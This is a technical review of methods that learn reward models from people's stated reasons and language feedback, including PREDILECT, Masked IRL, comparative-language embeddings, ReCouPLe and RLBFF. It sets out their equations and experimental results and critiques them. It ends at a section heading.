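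To test the method on real language, Peng and colleagues took descriptions of 20 reward functions from Lin and colleagues' flight game. They gave GPT-4 each description and a list of the eight features: arrival time, four airlines, longest stop, number of stops and price. GPT-4 returned a 1 for each relevant feature and a 0 for the others. For "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops", a correct map has a 1 for the two features about stops and a 0 for the other six. The reward model has to learn from the preference labels that the customer wants long stops but few of them, because the map records only which features are relevant. With these maps, the full method again learned an accurate reward from fewer pairs than were needed with comparisons alone.

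The researchers also recruited 36 people online and divided them into three groups of 12. One group only compared mushrooms, another also answered the feature questions, and the last did both and described what was important. Each person answered 30 queries. Reward models trained on the answers showed the same pattern as in the simulations. The researchers then compared the effort of the two groups that did more with that of the group that only made comparisons:

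| Compared with comparisons only (Peng and colleagues) | Feature questions | Feature questions and description |
|---|---|---|
| Harder to describe preferences | Yes (p = 0.02) | No clear difference (p = 0.43) |
| More frustrating | Yes (p = 0.01) | No clear difference (p = 0.19) |
| Took longer | Yes (p = 0.03) | No clear difference (p = 0.41) |

Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that describing the important features is more natural than giving feedback on all of them. But the people who wrote descriptions also answered the feature questions, so they had the most to do. Oddly, only the group with less to do took significantly longer than the comparison group. With 12 people per group, the difference may just reflect who ended up in which group, and the study could easily have missed any extra time that writing descriptions took.

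The inference from silence has a bigger limitation. Participants read the weights off a reward function that the researchers had given them, rather than expressing their own tastes, so they could see exactly which features had zero weight. This made their silence about a feature much more reliable than that of someone who has to work out why they liked something.

### Language models as parsers of reasons

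A reason can also show when something good or bad happened. In Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, people compared video clips of a simulated robot moving among three people towards a goal. The method uses their reasons as follows:

1. The person picks the better clip and can write why.
2. GPT-4 receives the text and a list of three features: distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed. For each feature mentioned, it returns whether the person approved and whether the value was high or low. "Did not hit a human" becomes distance to people, positive, high.
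3. A program searches the preferred clip for the stretch where that feature was highest or lowest, and marks the stretch as good or bad.
4. The reward model trains on the comparisons and on the marked stretches.

With $h^+$ for a good stretch and $h^-$ for a bad one, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} - \alpha_+ \hat R(h^+) + \alpha_- \hat R(h^-),$$

where $\hat R(h)$ is the discounted sum of predicted rewards over the stretch, and $\alpha_+$ and $\alpha_-$ are weights that the researchers choose. A comparison only constrains the total reward of a clip. The marked stretch helps the model work out which steps earned it.

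In two simulated tasks, the method learned faster with 200 queries than ordinary preference learning did with 400. But these tests strongly favoured the method, because the simulated reasons referred to forward speed in a running task and distance to the target in a reaching task, each of which makes up most of the true reward. The study with people is better evidence. Forty crowdworkers, 20 for each method, provided 400 preferences per method. The robot trained with reasons reached a reward of just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained on comparisons alone.

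Holk and colleagues also checked GPT-4's parsing against a human labeller. It identified features correctly 86 per cent of the time, approval or disapproval 77 per cent, and high or low values 80 per cent. In 11.5 per cent of cases it added a feature the person had not mentioned. Most of its errors fitted the robot's general goal, which the prompt described. GPT-4 apparently relied on common sense, which carries the same risk as in FLEX.

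PREDILECT does not treat silence as evidence, and if a participant writes no explanation, it learns from the comparison alone. Participants who had a preference gave a reason only 61 per cent of the time, and the instructions told them to leave the box blank if they were unsure why they preferred a clip. When a participant omits a feature, PREDILECT only misses a chance to learn more about it, whereas swapping would treat the feature as irrelevant.

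Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, do use silence, but without assuming that the reward is a sum over features. Their reward model learns from demonstrations paired with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o marks which of the 19 numbers that describe the scene are relevant, with $m_j = 1$ for relevant and $m_j = 0$ for irrelevant. Training then adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the reward:

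$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \sum_j (1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\big|.$$

Here $s$ is the state, $s^{(j)}$ is the same state with noise added to its $j$th number, and $\ell$ is the instruction. On average, a model that received the instruction without this penalty needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well. The penalty also tolerates errors in the masks better than deleting the irrelevant numbers does. Deleting numbers based on GPT-4o's masks led to poor performance, probably because the reward model could not recover information that GPT-4o had wrongly removed.

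The quality of the masks depended on how clear the instruction was. In the table below, precision is the share of the numbers GPT-4o marked that were relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant numbers that it marked.

| Instruction (Masked IRL) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguous, such as "Stay away" | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by a language model | 0.71 | 0.88 |

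For the last row, GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path and guessed what the person was avoiding. This removed many irrelevant numbers from the masks but did not recover the missing relevant ones. Missing relevant numbers are the more serious error because they train the model to ignore something the person cares about, while irrelevant numbers make learning slower.

### When silence does not mean irrelevance

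People often leave out things that matter to them. They may give only the main reason, or think the others are too obvious to mention. Suppose someone choosing between two flights values the chosen flight's price 2 points more than the other's, and its airline, arrival time and number of stops 1 point more each. The chosen flight leads by 5 points, and the person says "because it's cheaper". Swapping one of the unmentioned features between the flights leaves a lead of 3, and swapping two leaves a lead of 1, so those six labels are correct. Swapping all three puts the chosen flight 1 point behind, so the seventh label is wrong. Even the correct labels pull the weights on the three unmentioned features towards zero, though none of those weights should be zero.

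A list of possible reasons might jog people's memory, but an unticked box is ambiguous too. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) let people tick any number of reasons, such as safe clearance or a shorter path, and train the model to predict 0 for each unticked reason. Someone in a hurry may tick only one reason when several applied, and the model is then trained to predict 0 for the others.

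*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies the same ambiguity in demonstrations. If a person carries a cup past a laptop at varying distances, the distance may not matter to them, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The demonstrations look the same either way. The robot finds features that vary a lot, uses a language model to discard those unlikely to matter, and asks about the rest. In a study with 12 people, the researchers explained all four goals at the start and repeated them before each condition. Extra demonstrations without guidance still made the learned reward slightly worse, by 0.018 on a normalised scale. When the robot named the neglected feature, extra demonstrations improved the reward by 0.021. Evidently, people can neglect a goal they know about until someone draws attention to it.

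*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies this idea to comparisons, with a robot that asks people to focus on the features it is unsure about. A program could check a person's reason with a similar question. Before generating 31 pairs from the person's silence about five features, it could show them one of those pairs and ask whether their preference still holds.

When it isn't clear whether people are choosing their behaviour to be informative, assuming that they are is the riskier mistake. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that watches someone walk along a pavement beside some grass. If the person is teaching, staying off the grass means that the grass is forbidden. If the person is just walking somewhere, it means very little. They prove that, for any shared measure of success $U$,

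$$U(\text{teacher, literal robot}) \ge U(\text{non-teacher, literal robot}) \ge U(\text{non-teacher, pragmatic robot}).$$

The first inequality holds because a teacher adapts to the literal robot and so does at least as well with it as someone who isn't teaching. The second holds because the literal robot is by definition the best response to someone who isn't teaching. Taking a teacher literally is therefore never worse than looking for implicit lessons in the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching.

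Milli and Dragan also tested this on demonstrations from 60 people. The pragmatic robot was no better than the literal one even when people were trying to teach, and the model of a non-teacher was a better fit for about 30 per cent of those people. That result is about actions. In the coloured-shapes game, where live human teachers wrote to the learner, the pragmatic learner did beat the literal one, but its assumptions matched how those teachers wrote. A developer who collects reasons from new people would need to check that the assumptions also match how they write before using a pragmatic learner.

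Swapping is also harder with text because an answer has no separate fields for tone and level of detail, as a flight has for price and airline. Peng and colleagues mention toxicity as a property that would be difficult to swap between two texts. A language model can rewrite an answer to change one property, but *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) warns that this may change others as well. As a partial remedy, its method pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, so that the reward model learns not to reward features such as bullet points when the content is irrelevant. *RewardExplainer* (2026) prompts a language model to remove one property from an answer and change as little else as possible. The language model can return nothing if no controlled edit is possible, so some pairs will never be created.

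Some rewards are not sums over features. Peng and colleagues point out that a person may prefer footballs to basketballs without having any view on bounciness, colour or size. Features can also interact. Suppose someone's rewards for wine are 3 for chilled white, 2 for room-temperature red, 1 for room-temperature white and 0 for chilled red. Offered a chilled white and a room-temperature red, they choose the white "because it's cold". Swapping the unmentioned colours produces a chilled red and a room-temperature white, and copying the original label ranks the chilled red first, although this person would prefer the white. Masked IRL can represent such a reward, but if its mask left out colour because nobody mentioned it, training would push the model towards the same mistake.

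## Placing words and behaviour in one vector space

Swapping and masking only work if someone has already listed the features of a situation, such as the price of a flight or the position of a laptop. A robot that works from camera images has no such list. To avoid needing one, some researchers put trajectories and sentences in a shared embedding space, where a sentence's vector aligns with the vector of the behaviour it describes.

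The inner product measures how well two vectors line up. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so the inner product of (3, 1) and (1, 0) is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.

### Learning directions from described pairs

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, built a shared space for trajectories and comparative sentences such as "move farther from the stove". Their program first learns what such sentences mean from training examples, each consisting of two trajectories, A and B, and a sentence describing how B differs from A. The sentence does not express a preference, so "move faster" fits any pair in which B is faster, even if every user would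 rather have A.

One neural network turns the trajectories into embeddings $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$. T5, a language model pretrained on text, turns the sentence into an embedding $\psi$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log \sigma\big(\psi^\top(\phi_B - \phi_A)\big),$$

which gets smaller as the change from A to B lines up better with the sentence. A further term penalises trajectory vectors longer than 1 and sentence vectors whose length is far from 1. Otherwise training could reduce the loss just by making the vectors longer. The drawback is that the length of a sentence vector can't express the difference between "a little faster" and "much faster".

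The researchers trained the program on two simulated robot arms. One picked up a cube near a bottle, and the other pressed a button.

| Data and results (Yang and colleagues) | Cube | Button |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 448 | 324 |
| Sentences | 629 | 660 |
| Accuracy with T5 frozen | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Accuracy with T5 also trained | 84.9% | 82.9% |

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples in which the inner product of the sentence vector and the vector for the change from A to B is positive. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Training T5 raised accuracy by eight or nine percentage points, probably because a general language model gives "move faster" and "move slower" similar vectors, while this task requires vectors that point in opposite directions. After training, the inner product still had the wrong sign in roughly one example in six.

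The method still used some hand-made features. The researchers listed five for the cube task and three for the button task, including height, speed and distance to an object. They wrote sentences about each feature, had GPT-3.5 rephrase them, and used the measured features to match sentences to pairs. The networks don't take this list as input, so people could write the descriptions instead, but the researchers did not test that.

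### From a correction to a preference

Once the space is ready, the robot shows a person one trajectory, and the person says how to improve it. The program adds the sentence vector $\psi$ to the trajectory's embedding $\phi$ to get $\phi + \psi$, the embedding of an imagined, improved trajectory. The robot does not have to produce this trajectory, because the program only needs its embedding to train a reward network $r$.

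The explicit preference is for the imagined trajectory over the one the person saw:

$$P_{\text{explicit}} = \sigma\big(r(\phi+\psi) - r(\phi)\big).$$

The person could also have asked for a different change. Yang and colleagues take the choice of sentence as evidence that the requested change would help more than the others. The program samples other sentences from its collection, with vectors $\psi'$, and trains on the implicit preference

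$$P_{\text{implicit}} = \sigma\big(r(\phi+\psi) - r(\phi+\psi')\big).$$

This is pragmatic inference, but it requires weaker assumptions than swapping. Someone who asks for more distance from the stove may still care about speed, as long as distance matters more at that moment.

Suppose the space has two dimensions, distance from the stove and speed, and the robot shows a trajectory at (0.2, 0.4). "Move farther from the stove" is the vector (1, 0), so the imagined trajectory is at (1.2, 0.4). "Move faster" is the vector (0, 1) and would have led to (0.2, 1.4). If the reward network currently gives one point per unit in each dimension, the explicit probability is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ and the implicit probability is 0.5. Training on the explicit preference raises the value of distance, and training on the implicit preference also lowers the value of speed relative to distance.

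The reward needs to be non-linear for this to work well. If it were a weighted sum $w^\top\phi$, the explicit difference would be

$$w^\top(\phi+\psi) - w^\top\phi = w^\top\psi,$$

and the trajectory would drop out. "Move faster" would then mean that faster is always better. If a person asked a slow robot to speed up and a fast one to slow down, the two corrections would largely cancel. The neural network that Yang and colleagues use can learn a preferred speed in between. However, since sentence vectors are about as long as the longest trajectory vectors, some imagined trajectories lie far from any real one. The reward network may then be learning about behaviour the robot cannot produce.

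Yang and colleagues also tried using the space without a reward model. The robot searched a stored set for the trajectory that best matched the requested change, showed it, and received another correction. In simulation, the trajectories improved over 15 rounds but did not reach the optimum. The robot treated each correction separately, so it could cycle between good but imperfect trajectories. A reward model avoids this by learning from all the corrections together.

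In simulations with three artificial users per task, the reward model learned faster from sentences than from comparisons, and the two preferences worked better together than either did alone. However, these users compared the robot's trajectory with the best possible one and tended to mention the feature where matching the best trajectory would add the most reward. The implicit preference assumes that users do this, but a real person may mention whatever is easiest to notice.

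### Ten people and a spoon

In the user study, a real robot arm had to take a spoon from a hook above a pan without passing over the pan. To prepare the shared space, the researchers used another 321 recorded trajectories and 496 sentences. GPT again helped to produce the sentences, which covered speed, distance from the pan and success at picking up the spoon. The researchers recorded 32 more trajectories for the study.

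Ten people used both methods, half starting with each. In one condition they watched a trajectory and typed a correction, and in the other they chose between two trajectories. Each condition had 20 queries. After every five, the robot showed the trajectory that its reward model ranked highest, and the person rated it.

Survey scores, which covered matters such as trust and how quickly the robot seemed to adapt, averaged 23.9 per cent higher with language. Ratings of the robot's chosen trajectories were also significantly higher over the whole session. Each language query took 11.3 per cent less time, including typing. This is probably because people had only one trajectory to watch, so the saving would depend on how long the trajectories are. Most participants still found comparisons convenient:

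| Participants satisfied with each method (Yang and colleagues) | Language | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

With language feedback, the average rating of the robot's chosen trajectory fell between the fifth query and the tenth. Yang and colleagues suggest that the earlier rating may have been too high by chance, since that rating varied a lot between people, or that people were more lenient at first. They did not test either explanation.

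The instructions also helped participants word their feedback by giving "move faster", "avoid the pan better" and "be more adept at picking up the spoon" as examples, which match the three features from pretraining. Participants were told to avoid the pan, so speed was the main thing left to personal taste. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited to objects that appeared in the pretraining data. The space might also have no useful direction for a complaint about the robot's noise.

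*Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to choose which trajectory to show next, based on how much the person's answer is likely to reveal. This raised survey scores by an average of 8.31 per cent over random selection. Ratings of the robot's chosen trajectory were also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Splitting the reward along a reason

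Yang and colleagues replace the comparison with a sentence, whereas ReCouPLe, which Hwang and colleagues developed for problems like the toy-box example, keeps the comparison and adds a rationale. ReCouPLe also skips the pretraining on described pairs. It uses a frozen T5 to produce the sentence vectors and trains the trajectory encoder only on the comparisons and their rationales.

T5 turns the description of the task into a vector $\theta$ and the rationale into a vector $\psi$. The reward of a trajectory is the inner product $\phi^\top\theta$. The program splits the trajectory's embedding into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

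$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

The reward is likewise the sum of the explained reward, $r_\parallel = \phi_\parallel^\top\theta$, and the remainder, $r_\perp = \phi_\perp^\top\theta$.

Suppose trajectories A and B have embeddings (3, 1) and (1, 2), the reason is (1, 0) and the task is (1, 1). The parts along the reason are (3, 0) and (1, 0), which leaves (0, 1) and (0, 2). Because the task vector is (1, 1), each reward is just the sum of the entries:

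| | A | B | A minus B | P(A preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained reward | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Remainder | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.73 |

If the person chose A for the stated reason, the explained reward should account for the choice. Training combines three terms to bring this about:

1. The reason loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, calculated from the explained reward alone. Here it is $-\log 0.88 \approx 0.13$.
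2. A consistency loss stops the remainder from accounting for the choice. The equality variant penalises any difference between the remainders, which here costs $(1-2)^2 = 1$. The inequality variant only encourages the explained reward to favour A by more than the remainder does. It costs $-\log\sigma(2-(-1)) \approx 0.05$, plus 0.31 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the total.
3. A ratio term penalises the model if the explained reward makes up more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the total size, $|r_\parallel|/(|r_\parallel|+|r_\perp|)$. This discourages the encoder from moving the entire reward into the explained part. For A the fraction is 0.75, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the penalty would be 0.25.

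In this pair, B may be better in some other respect, and the person may have chosen A anyway because the stated reason mattered more. The equality variant pushes the model to remove B's advantage, while the inequality variant largely leaves it in place. The equality variant therefore suits comparisons in which the options differ in little besides the stated reason, and the inequality variant suits those in which they also differ in other ways.

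### What the text encoder has to know

Substituting the projection into the explained reward gives

$$r_\parallel = \frac{(\phi^\top\psi)(\psi^\top\theta)}{\|\psi\|^2}.$$

Training can change $\phi^\top\psi$, which measures how far the trajectory points along the reason. It cannot change $\psi^\top\theta$, because both vectors come from the frozen text encoder. The explained reward is therefore always multiplied by the inner product of the reason and the task. Keeping the same trajectories and reason but changing the task vector shows how much this matters:

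| Task vector | Inner product with reason | Explained reward of A | Explained reward of B | P(A preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.88 |
| (0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −3 | −1 | 0.12 |

If the inner product is zero, changing the trajectory encoder cannot affect the probability, so the model learns nothing from the reason loss. If the inner product is negative, training would move the preferred trajectory away from the reason the person gave.

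ReCouPLe thus relies on T5 to recognise that a reason is relevant to a task. The experiments made this fairly easy. For example, one task description was "pick up larger cube to target sphere", and the reason was that the cube is larger. A person might instead give a good reason that shares no words with the task, such as "I was worried about the carpet".

### Swapping the colours

Hwang and colleagues first tested ReCouPLe on simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick or pull it, and always blue when the task was to place or push it. Each task had 1,000 artificial comparisons, and the reason given for every one was that the cube is larger. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still scored the better trajectory higher.

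The ReCouPLe paper tests its method against two simpler ones. One learned from comparisons alone. The other, adapted from Peng and colleagues' feature-level preferences, used the reason in an extra loss but did not split the reward.

| Accuracy after the colour swap (Hwang and colleagues) | Comparisons only | Reason as extra loss | ReCouPLe, equality | ReCouPLe, inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
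| Trained on two tasks: pick | 0.600 | 0.620 | 0.820 | 0.633 |
| Trained on two tasks: place | 0.820 | 0.800 | 0.940 | 0.807 |
| Trained on four tasks: pick | 0.707 | 0.700 | 0.773 | 0.600 |
| Trained on four tasks: push | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trained on four tasks: place | 0.840 | 0.807 | 0.880 | 0.807 |
| Trained on four tasks: pull | 0.907 | 0.913 | 0.860 | 0.867 |

The equality variant helped a lot with two tasks. With four tasks, it averaged 0.878 against 0.864 for comparisons alone, and it did worse than both simpler methods on pulling. The inequality variant did worse than comparisons alone in four of the six rows. That fits its design, because the cubes differed in little besides size and colour and there was only one reason to give.

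The benefit was much clearer when the models worked from camera images than in these tests, where they received each cube's size, colour and position as numbers. With four tasks, accuracy on images ranged from 0.533 to 0.867 for comparisons alone, from 0.807 to 0.967 with the reason as an extra loss, and from 0.960 to 1.000 for both variants of ReCouPLe. With two tasks, the comparison-only model scored 0.167 on picking, while the equality variant scored 0.707. The comparison-only score is far below chance, so that model was evidently relying on colour.

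In the four-task test with numerical inputs, removing the consistency loss reduced average accuracy from 0.878 to 0.745, which is worse than ignoring reasons altogether. Also removing the ratio term made little difference. Reasons apparently help only if training also keeps the model from attributing the choice to anything else.

The word "larger" may contribute less to these results than it seems. The trajectory encoder starts with no link between that word and the size of a cube. If every comparison showed a large red cube and a small blue one, the encoder could put redness along the reason's direction and satisfy all three losses. This is less likely because the same reason also appears in tasks where the larger cube is blue, which makes size the simplest property that fits the reason in every task.

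All of the ReCouPLe models learned from at least two tasks. The formulas suggest that a person teaching a single task, and always giving the same reason, would gain much less. In the toy-box example, the reason would not resolve the ambiguity unless the encoder had already learned what "larger" looks like. Yang and colleagues' described pairs supply that kind of knowledge, so combining the two methods would make sense.

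### Varied reasons and new tasks

Hwang and colleagues also used a set of tasks in which a robot arm moves a puck, with more varied reasons such as "lifts puck cleanly". Each task's true reward is a weighted sum of components like grip and progress towards the goal. To generate a reason, a program calculated how much each component $j$ favoured the preferred trajectory, $\Delta_j$, and sampled one with probability

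$$P(\text{reason } j) = \frac{e^{\Delta_j}}{\sum_k e^{\Delta_k}}.$$

If three components favoured the trajectory by 2, 1 and 0 points, the program would cite them about 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. This imitates people who usually mention the main reason and sometimes a lesser one. But the program always had access to the true reward and could cite only components that were part of it.

The models learned from 2,000 comparisons for each of three tasks: pushing the puck, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it over a wall to a goal. They were then tested on lifting the puck to a goal with no wall. Because the reward is an inner product with the task description, the model can score behaviour on a new task from its description, without new comparisons.

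On the new task, the equality variant reached an accuracy of 0.663 and the inequality variant 0.627, compared with 0.547 for comparisons alone. Robots trained with ReCouPLe's rewards also did better than those trained with the other learned rewards. But the accuracy test used only 100 pairs, and 0.663 is still closer to chance than to the accuracy of a dependable reward model. On one of the training tasks, pushing past a wall, accuracy fell from 0.893 with comparisons alone to 0.843 and 0.823 with the two variants.

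A test with coloured backgrounds gave stronger results. In the pushing task, good trajectories had a blue background and bad ones a grey background. For pushing past a wall, the colours were the other way round. The researchers then swapped the backgrounds:

| Accuracy after the background swap (Hwang and colleagues) | Push | Push past wall |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only, one task | 0.233 | 0.113 |
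| Comparisons only, both tasks | 0.367 | 0.227 |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 0.713 | 0.760 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 0.793 | 0.900 |

The inequality variant was better here, where the reasons varied and the trajectories differed in many ways. A developer would therefore need to know roughly how varied people's reasons are before choosing a variant.

### Other wordings, fewer reasons and more comparisons

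Hwang and colleagues returned to the two-task cube test to vary the reasons and the amount of data. Replacing the single reason with 16 phrasings per task raised the equality variant's accuracy from 0.820 to 0.867 on picking and from 0.940 to 0.967 on placing. The phrasings included "smaller cube is not picked" and even "red cube is larger", which mentions the spurious feature. The inequality variant hardly changed. The phrasings all expressed the same idea, so the test provides little evidence about people who give different reasons for the same choice.

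The equality variant also worked when only some of the comparisons had reasons, with an accuracy on picking of 0.783 when 25 per cent had them. Hwang and colleagues compare this with 0.540 for a model trained only on picking, without reasons. The model trained on both tasks without reasons is a fairer baseline. It scored 0.600, so the difference is still large. Oddly, accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.767, when half the comparisons had reasons, so differences of a point or two probably mean nothing. Working with few reasons is useful because people often leave them out, as they did in the PREDILECT study.

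The researchers then varied the number of comparisons per task. Accuracy on picking after the colour swap was:

| Method (Hwang and colleagues) | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 0.573 | 0.627 | 0.600 | 0.693 |
| Reason as extra loss | 0.540 | 0.613 | 0.620 | 0.760 |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 0.733 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.913 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 0.547 | 0.580 | 0.633 | 0.793 |

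The equality variant did better with 200 comparisons than comparisons alone did with 2,000, although these counts leave out the effort of giving reasons. On placing, 2,000 comparisons alone did slightly better than the equality variant with 200, scoring 0.767 to 0.747.

Hwang and colleagues write that the simpler methods quickly reach a ceiling, but the picking results do not support this. Between 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons, the comparison-only model and the equality variant each gained about nine points, and the other two methods gained more. On placing, those first two models got slightly worse over the same range. More data may therefore narrow the gap on some tasks, but the experiment stops too early to show whether it would close.

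### Human language and real robots

All of the ReCouPLe tests used simulation and reasons that a program generated from the true reward. Hwang and colleagues warn that real rationales may be noisy or costly to collect. A wrong reason could also do more harm than a missing one. Suppose someone prefers a trajectory because the cube is larger but says that the robot moved smoothly. The reason loss would attribute the preference to smoothness, and the equality variant would push the model to discount size as an explanation.

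Nobody appears to have tested the projection method on reasons written by people, but later studies have tried related methods with real robots or real language. In Masked IRL, Hwang and colleagues (a different group) also use T5 to turn sentences into vectors. Their program converts each vector into a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for every number that describes the scene, so the reward network receives

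$$h = \gamma \odot s + \beta,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The sentence can then make the distance to a laptop count for more and the angle of a cup for less. But unlike an embedding learned from images, this needs a scene that someone has already described in numbers.

In a test on a real robot, two experts guided an arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The researchers measured how much true reward the robot lost when it picked the trajectory that its learned reward ranked highest. Compared with a model that received the sentences but no masks, the loss was 44.8 per cent lower with masks from GPT-4o and 59.4 per cent lower with perfect masks. The method therefore worked with imperfect human movements, though the experts were demonstrating preferences they had been given.

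Later studies with people's own words have mostly returned to explicit features. Abi Nader and colleagues used a fixed list of features in their driving study. In FLEX, the system from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a language model writes the list as corrections come in. In its user study, 12 people watched a simulated arm and typed five corrections in a row for each method they tried. They rated FLEX significantly higher than a method that could only add features, for task performance and for understanding what they meant. The researchers then combined the typed corrections with demonstrations that experts recorded on a physical arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

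A person can read an explicit list and see what the robot has misunderstood, which is much harder with a direction in an embedding space. However, FLEX needs features that people can name, and its developers expect trouble with fast movements and soft objects, where words may not be enough. Learned embeddings could be more useful there, but they would still need training examples that connect such behaviour to what people say about it.

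## Extracting yes-or-no criteria from written critiques

A chatbot's answer doesn't come with a list of features such as speed or distance to a laptop, but people who critique answers name the properties they care about. "The code has no comments" names a property and indicates that the answer lacks it, which is enough for a yes-or-no training label. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, turns such remarks into training data on a large scale. The name stands for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback.

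### Where the critiques come from

The critiques come from HelpSteer3-Feedback, an open dataset of 40,821 samples from the same team. Each sample has a prompt, two answers from different language models, and up to three human critiques of each answer. As Wang, Zeng and colleagues explain in *HelpSteer3* (2025), the prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT and covered general questions, science, coding and languages other than English. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries wrote the critiques in English, each 50 to 250 words long. They could look at both answers before finishing and check facts online, but could not use language models. Every critique had to begin by calling the answer not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful.

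Three to five people reviewed each answer, and the researchers removed some of the disagreement by keeping only the three critiques whose ratings were closest. They also dropped prompts on which those three still differed widely, because outliers in the early data had tended to be wrong.

### From a paragraph to a label

One critique in the RLBFF paper concerns a corrected piece of code. The annotator calls the answer mostly helpful because it fixes the problem, provides the full code and follows the user's requirements. But the annotator would have liked inline comments, especially at line 5, where "<=" had become "<". One of the resulting labels is "includes inline comments: no". The pipeline works as follows:

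1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, reads the critique without the conversation and lists the criteria it contains. For each one, it quotes the supporting words and marks the criterion as fulfilled, not fulfilled or partially fulfilled.
2. A program looks for the quoted words in the critique and discards the criterion if nothing matches closely. This removes 2.2 per cent of criteria.
3. The program removes "helpfulness", which makes up 4.5 per cent of the raw list only because every critique has the same opening phrase.
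4. It removes the criteria marked as partially fulfilled, which are 13.8 per cent. Of the rest, 64.6 per cent are marked yes and 35.4 per cent no.
5. It turns each criterion into an embedding and keeps it only if both other annotators have a criterion with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. "Correctness" can therefore match "accuracy of information".

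DeepSeek-V3 produced 1.2 million criteria. The first three filters removed roughly a fifth of them, and the agreement filter removed about nine-tenths of the rest, leaving about 100,000. Each remaining criterion appears once for each of three annotators, so there are about 33,000 labels, with 1,414 different wordings. Critiques that had any criteria left had 1.27 on average, which implies that only about a third of the answers have any labels.

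In the code example, the complaint about comments becomes a training label only if the other two annotators also mentioned comments. They may well have, because the instructions encouraged everyone reviewing code to consider whether it had enough comments. So agreement between annotators partly reflects what the researchers asked them to look for.

### Invented criteria, lost degrees and minority reasons

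In early tests without the quotation requirement, the language model often made up criteria that the annotator had not mentioned. The matching step catches invented quotations, but a real quotation can still be paired with the wrong criterion or verdict. Wang and colleagues therefore asked three volunteers to compare 126 random labels with the critiques they came from. A majority of the volunteers agreed with 112 of them (88.9 per cent). With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 93 per cent. The volunteers' agreement with one another had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.447, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so some labels were probably hard to judge. The volunteers checked only whether each label matched the critique, so a label could pass even if the annotator had misjudged the answer.

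Step 4 discards information about degree. Wang and colleagues argue that "slightly" and "moderately" mean different things to different annotators, and that nobody can tell whether "partially" means 25 per cent or 75 per cent. That is a fair point, but discarding degree leaves the model without examples of answers that are somewhat clear or mostly accurate. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instead has a language model grade each criterion on a scale up to 100. The model used more than 90 different values. With one set of criteria, preferred answers scored 18.7 points higher on average than rejected ones, but 28 per cent of the scores for rejected answers were still 80 or above. The grades evidently contain information that a yes or no would lose, but also a lot of noise.

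The agreement filter is the most drastic step. If each of three annotators independently has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning a real but minor fault, all three will mention it in only one case in eight. If each has a 90 per cent chance of mentioning something obvious, all three will do so in about three cases in four. The filter therefore favours obvious and general criteria, and it removes the bug that only one expert noticed. This fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' reason for collecting several critiques, which is that "different people may identify distinct areas for improvement".

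Lowering the similarity threshold to 0.7 gave 95,000 labels and raising it to 0.9 gave 11,000, and both changes led to slightly worse reward models. But a lower threshold only accepts looser matches in wording. All three annotators must still raise the point, so the test doesn't show what would happen if only two had to. The published rule also compares only the criteria, and the paper describes no separate check that the annotators reached the same verdict.

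The labels also lose detail. More than half of the 1,414 wordings are single words such as "clarity", and the most common themes are clarity, accuracy and relevance. When a critique explains which claim is false and why, the label may just be "accuracy: no", and the reward model has to find the false claim itself. Each label carries at most one bit, as a comparison does, but the model is also given the criterion it applies to.

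### Scoring an answer on a named criterion

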